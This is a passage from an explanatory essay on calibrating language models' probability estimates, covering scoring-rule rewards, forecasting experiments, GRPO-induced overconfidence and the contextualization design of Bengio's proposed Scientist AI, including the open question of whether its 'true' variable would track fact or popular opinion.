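The expected reward increases with $p$, so the best policy is to give the likeliest answer and state its true probability. Log loss with the same weight can still favor a deliberate mistake. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the zero a deliberate mistake can earn.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, training with a reward for correctness alone gave a calibration error of 0.37, and the combined reward reduced it to 0.03. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Accuracy hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the overconfidence left by ordinary reward training comes largely from the choice of reward. The trained probability is still the probability that an answer is correct, so it refers to a real-world event only when the question is about one.

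Forecasting experiments reward the model for predicting real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and related news headlines. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was much better calibrated. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a proper scoring rule, showing it only information from before each event. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. Its forecasts, including those on Metaculus questions, also beat those of the untuned Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters.

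A proper reward doesn't help if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that a popular algorithm called GRPO makes models overconfident about uncertain outcomes. GRPO compares several replies to one question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 0.99, because 0.99 scores better by only 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.49 if it doesn't. But with only two replies, the division gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. Since 0.99 is better 70% of the time, training favours it. Removing the division solved the problem in their experiments.

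The trained probabilities are also specific to the population of questions used in training. Dai and colleagues' corrections for Metaculus and Polymarket made forecasts on Kalshi worse, and a model trained with rewards on prediction-market questions could similarly fail on hospital patients. A hospital would have to score the model's forecasts against its own patient records.

Using those records raises a further difficulty, because a forecast can change the outcome. If doctors move patients to intensive care whenever the model reports a high risk, a forecast of "moves to intensive care" partly makes itself true. If they respond with treatment that prevents the move, an accurate warning looks like a mistake. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, express the requirement for a consistent forecast as

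$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{release } q)\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the model's probability of outcome $y$ in context $x$, and "do" means that somebody actually releases the number $q$. Several numbers may satisfy the equation, or none. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat everyone with a forecast of at least 0.3. A forecast of 0.4 leads to a risk of 10%, a forecast of 0.1 leads to a risk of 40%, and no number is consistent. The hospital can avoid this by asking about the risk under a specified course of treatment. Bengio and colleagues would also train only on a fixed set of past records, so that no reward depends on what the model's own forecasts bring about.

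### Recording who said what

Scoring rules need an outcome for every training question, but nobody checks most of the claims people write. Bengio and colleagues want probabilities for those claims too. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, is under development at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. The 0.05 is meant to be the probability of rain, whereas a language model would assign a probability to that sequence of words.

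The proposal starts with a process called contextualization, which turns each piece of training text into one of two kinds of record, each with its own syntax. Direct measurements, the results of running a program and proven statements become factual records. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast about AI, the host described these as statements with "strong independent grounds". Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which has the form "someone wrote X" and includes the source and date. Even claims in scientific papers normally count as communication acts. In a hospital file, a blood pressure reading would become a factual record, and a nurse's comment that a patient "needs urgent review" would become a communication act.

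A record that the Flat Earth Society called the Earth flat is true, even though the claim is false. The system therefore has to explain why somebody made the claim, but it doesn't have to treat the claim as true. A component called the Explainer proposes possible explanations as statements in ordinary language, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Whenever the record is "someone wrote X", one of the proposed statements must be "X is true". The truth of X is a hidden variable, which the system has to estimate each time because it never observes it directly. In terms of the reporting formula, ordinary training fits only how often a statement appears, while this design tries to estimate separately how likely the event is and how writers behave.

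An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working. Writers say that it works in 80% of cases if it does and in 40% if it doesn't. After one favourable article, the probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.33$$

Three independent articles raise the probability that the drug works to 0.67, but three copies of one press release leave it at 0.33. A language model trained on any of these collections would have only claims that the drug works in its training data.

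The calculation depends on the 80% and the 40%. As with the bananas, the system can't learn such rates from text alone, because articles can read the same whether the drug is effective or the writers are just enthusiastic. It therefore needs the factual records. If they include measured results for other drugs, the system can learn how often writers are right and apply that to drugs without measurements. This works only if writers are about equally reliable in both cases.

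Formally, the predictor $Q$ should approximate a Bayesian posterior:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of records, and $P_0$ is a prior that favours short explanations. The training objective must have its minimum only at this posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could still recover ordinary token probabilities by asking how likely a given text is to continue with a given word. A token probability would then be the probability of an event, somebody writing that word, and it would have a different syntax from the probability that the statement is true.

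### What the theory assumes

Several conditions have to hold before such a number is a reliable guide to events:

- **A correct model is available.** At least one of the causal models that the system can consider must describe the world correctly.
- **The data are informative.** As the records accumulate, they must reveal as much about the correct model as everything that anyone could observe. The causes at work in the past must also continue to operate in the future.
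- **Facts explain text.** The best explanations of what people write must usually involve facts about the world, because those facts cause people's beliefs.
- **Words keep their meaning.** "X is true" must mean what a reader would expect, even on subjects with no factual records.
- **Training succeeds.** The predictor must get close to the posterior on the questions that people actually ask.

Bengio and colleagues argue informally for the last three assumptions or take them as premises, and derive their accuracy results from them. One result is that unjustified confidence, such as giving a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, becomes rare with enough computation. The proof is short because such an error requires a gap of more than 0.05 between the two probabilities, and the last assumption is that such gaps become rare.

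The result compares the predictor with the posterior, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the evidence determine it, but they acknowledge that a bad prior or too little data can make it inaccurate. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) suggested asking whether the posterior probability of some harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer even though the harm is uncertain. The answer still describes what the evidence supports, so somebody would have to compare the forecasts with outcomes to find out whether 90% of such harms occur.

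Nobody can yet make that comparison. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies what contextualization must achieve but provides no finished algorithm and no experiments. The experimental work on LawZero's research page tests whether language models detect disturbances to their internal activations, not whether relabelled text improves their probabilities. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

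### Would "true" come to mean "what people call true"?

The predictor never observes the truth of most claims, so the variable "X is true" gets its meaning from the records it helps to explain. A variable that meant "most people would call X true" might explain them just as well. The predictor would then report popular opinion as if it were fact, which the relabelling is supposed to prevent. This is a version of the problem AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has learned when its training data only show what people say.

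Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many records. The shape of the Earth accounts for measurements, satellite orbits and statements in many languages, and it has to be consistent with all of them. A variable that tracked opinion would need a separate explanation for each group that disagrees, and it wouldn't predict the measurements. Since the prior favours short explanations, the variable should be more likely to represent the fact than opinions about it. They also expect the structure of language to carry the meaning of "true" from subjects with measurements to subjects without them.

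The reply is convincing for the shape of the Earth, where there are many measurements and opinion depends on them. It is weaker where beliefs spread for reasons unrelated to the facts. If almost everyone repeats the same misconception and no record contradicts it, "people believe X" is also a short explanation of the data, and nothing in the data favours the truth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said most topics people would want to ask about have no established truth in the data, and gave psychology, history and society as examples.

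Bengio and colleagues present their reply as a set of premises that experiments should test, and they concede that the design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. When a listener at the talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the hidden variables might drift in meaning. He thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and suggested checking whether an ordinary language model would interpret the variables the same way. That check could catch a variable whose meaning had become bizarre, but not one that had come to mean "what people call true", because an ordinary language model learns from what people say.

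The 2026 paper proposes more demanding tests, which compare answers in the two syntaxes, check that paraphrases and translations get the same probability, and cover subjects on which the training data contain almost no facts. A predictor that consistently reported popular opinion could still pass the paraphrase and translation tests. Researchers could rule this out by choosing claims that most writers got wrong and that measurements later settled, such as claims that a medical treatment worked when trials later found it useless. They would remove those measurements from the training data, ask for the probability of each claim in factual syntax, and calculate the Brier score against the measured results. They would also include claims that writers got right, so that a predictor couldn't score well simply by contradicting popular opinion.

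Such an experiment could be run before a complete Scientist AI is built. The full design starts from an untrained network, but Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could also provide evidence. If the fine-tuned model did no better on these claims than the same model trained on the original text, the new syntax would have changed the form of the answers but not what their probabilities mean.
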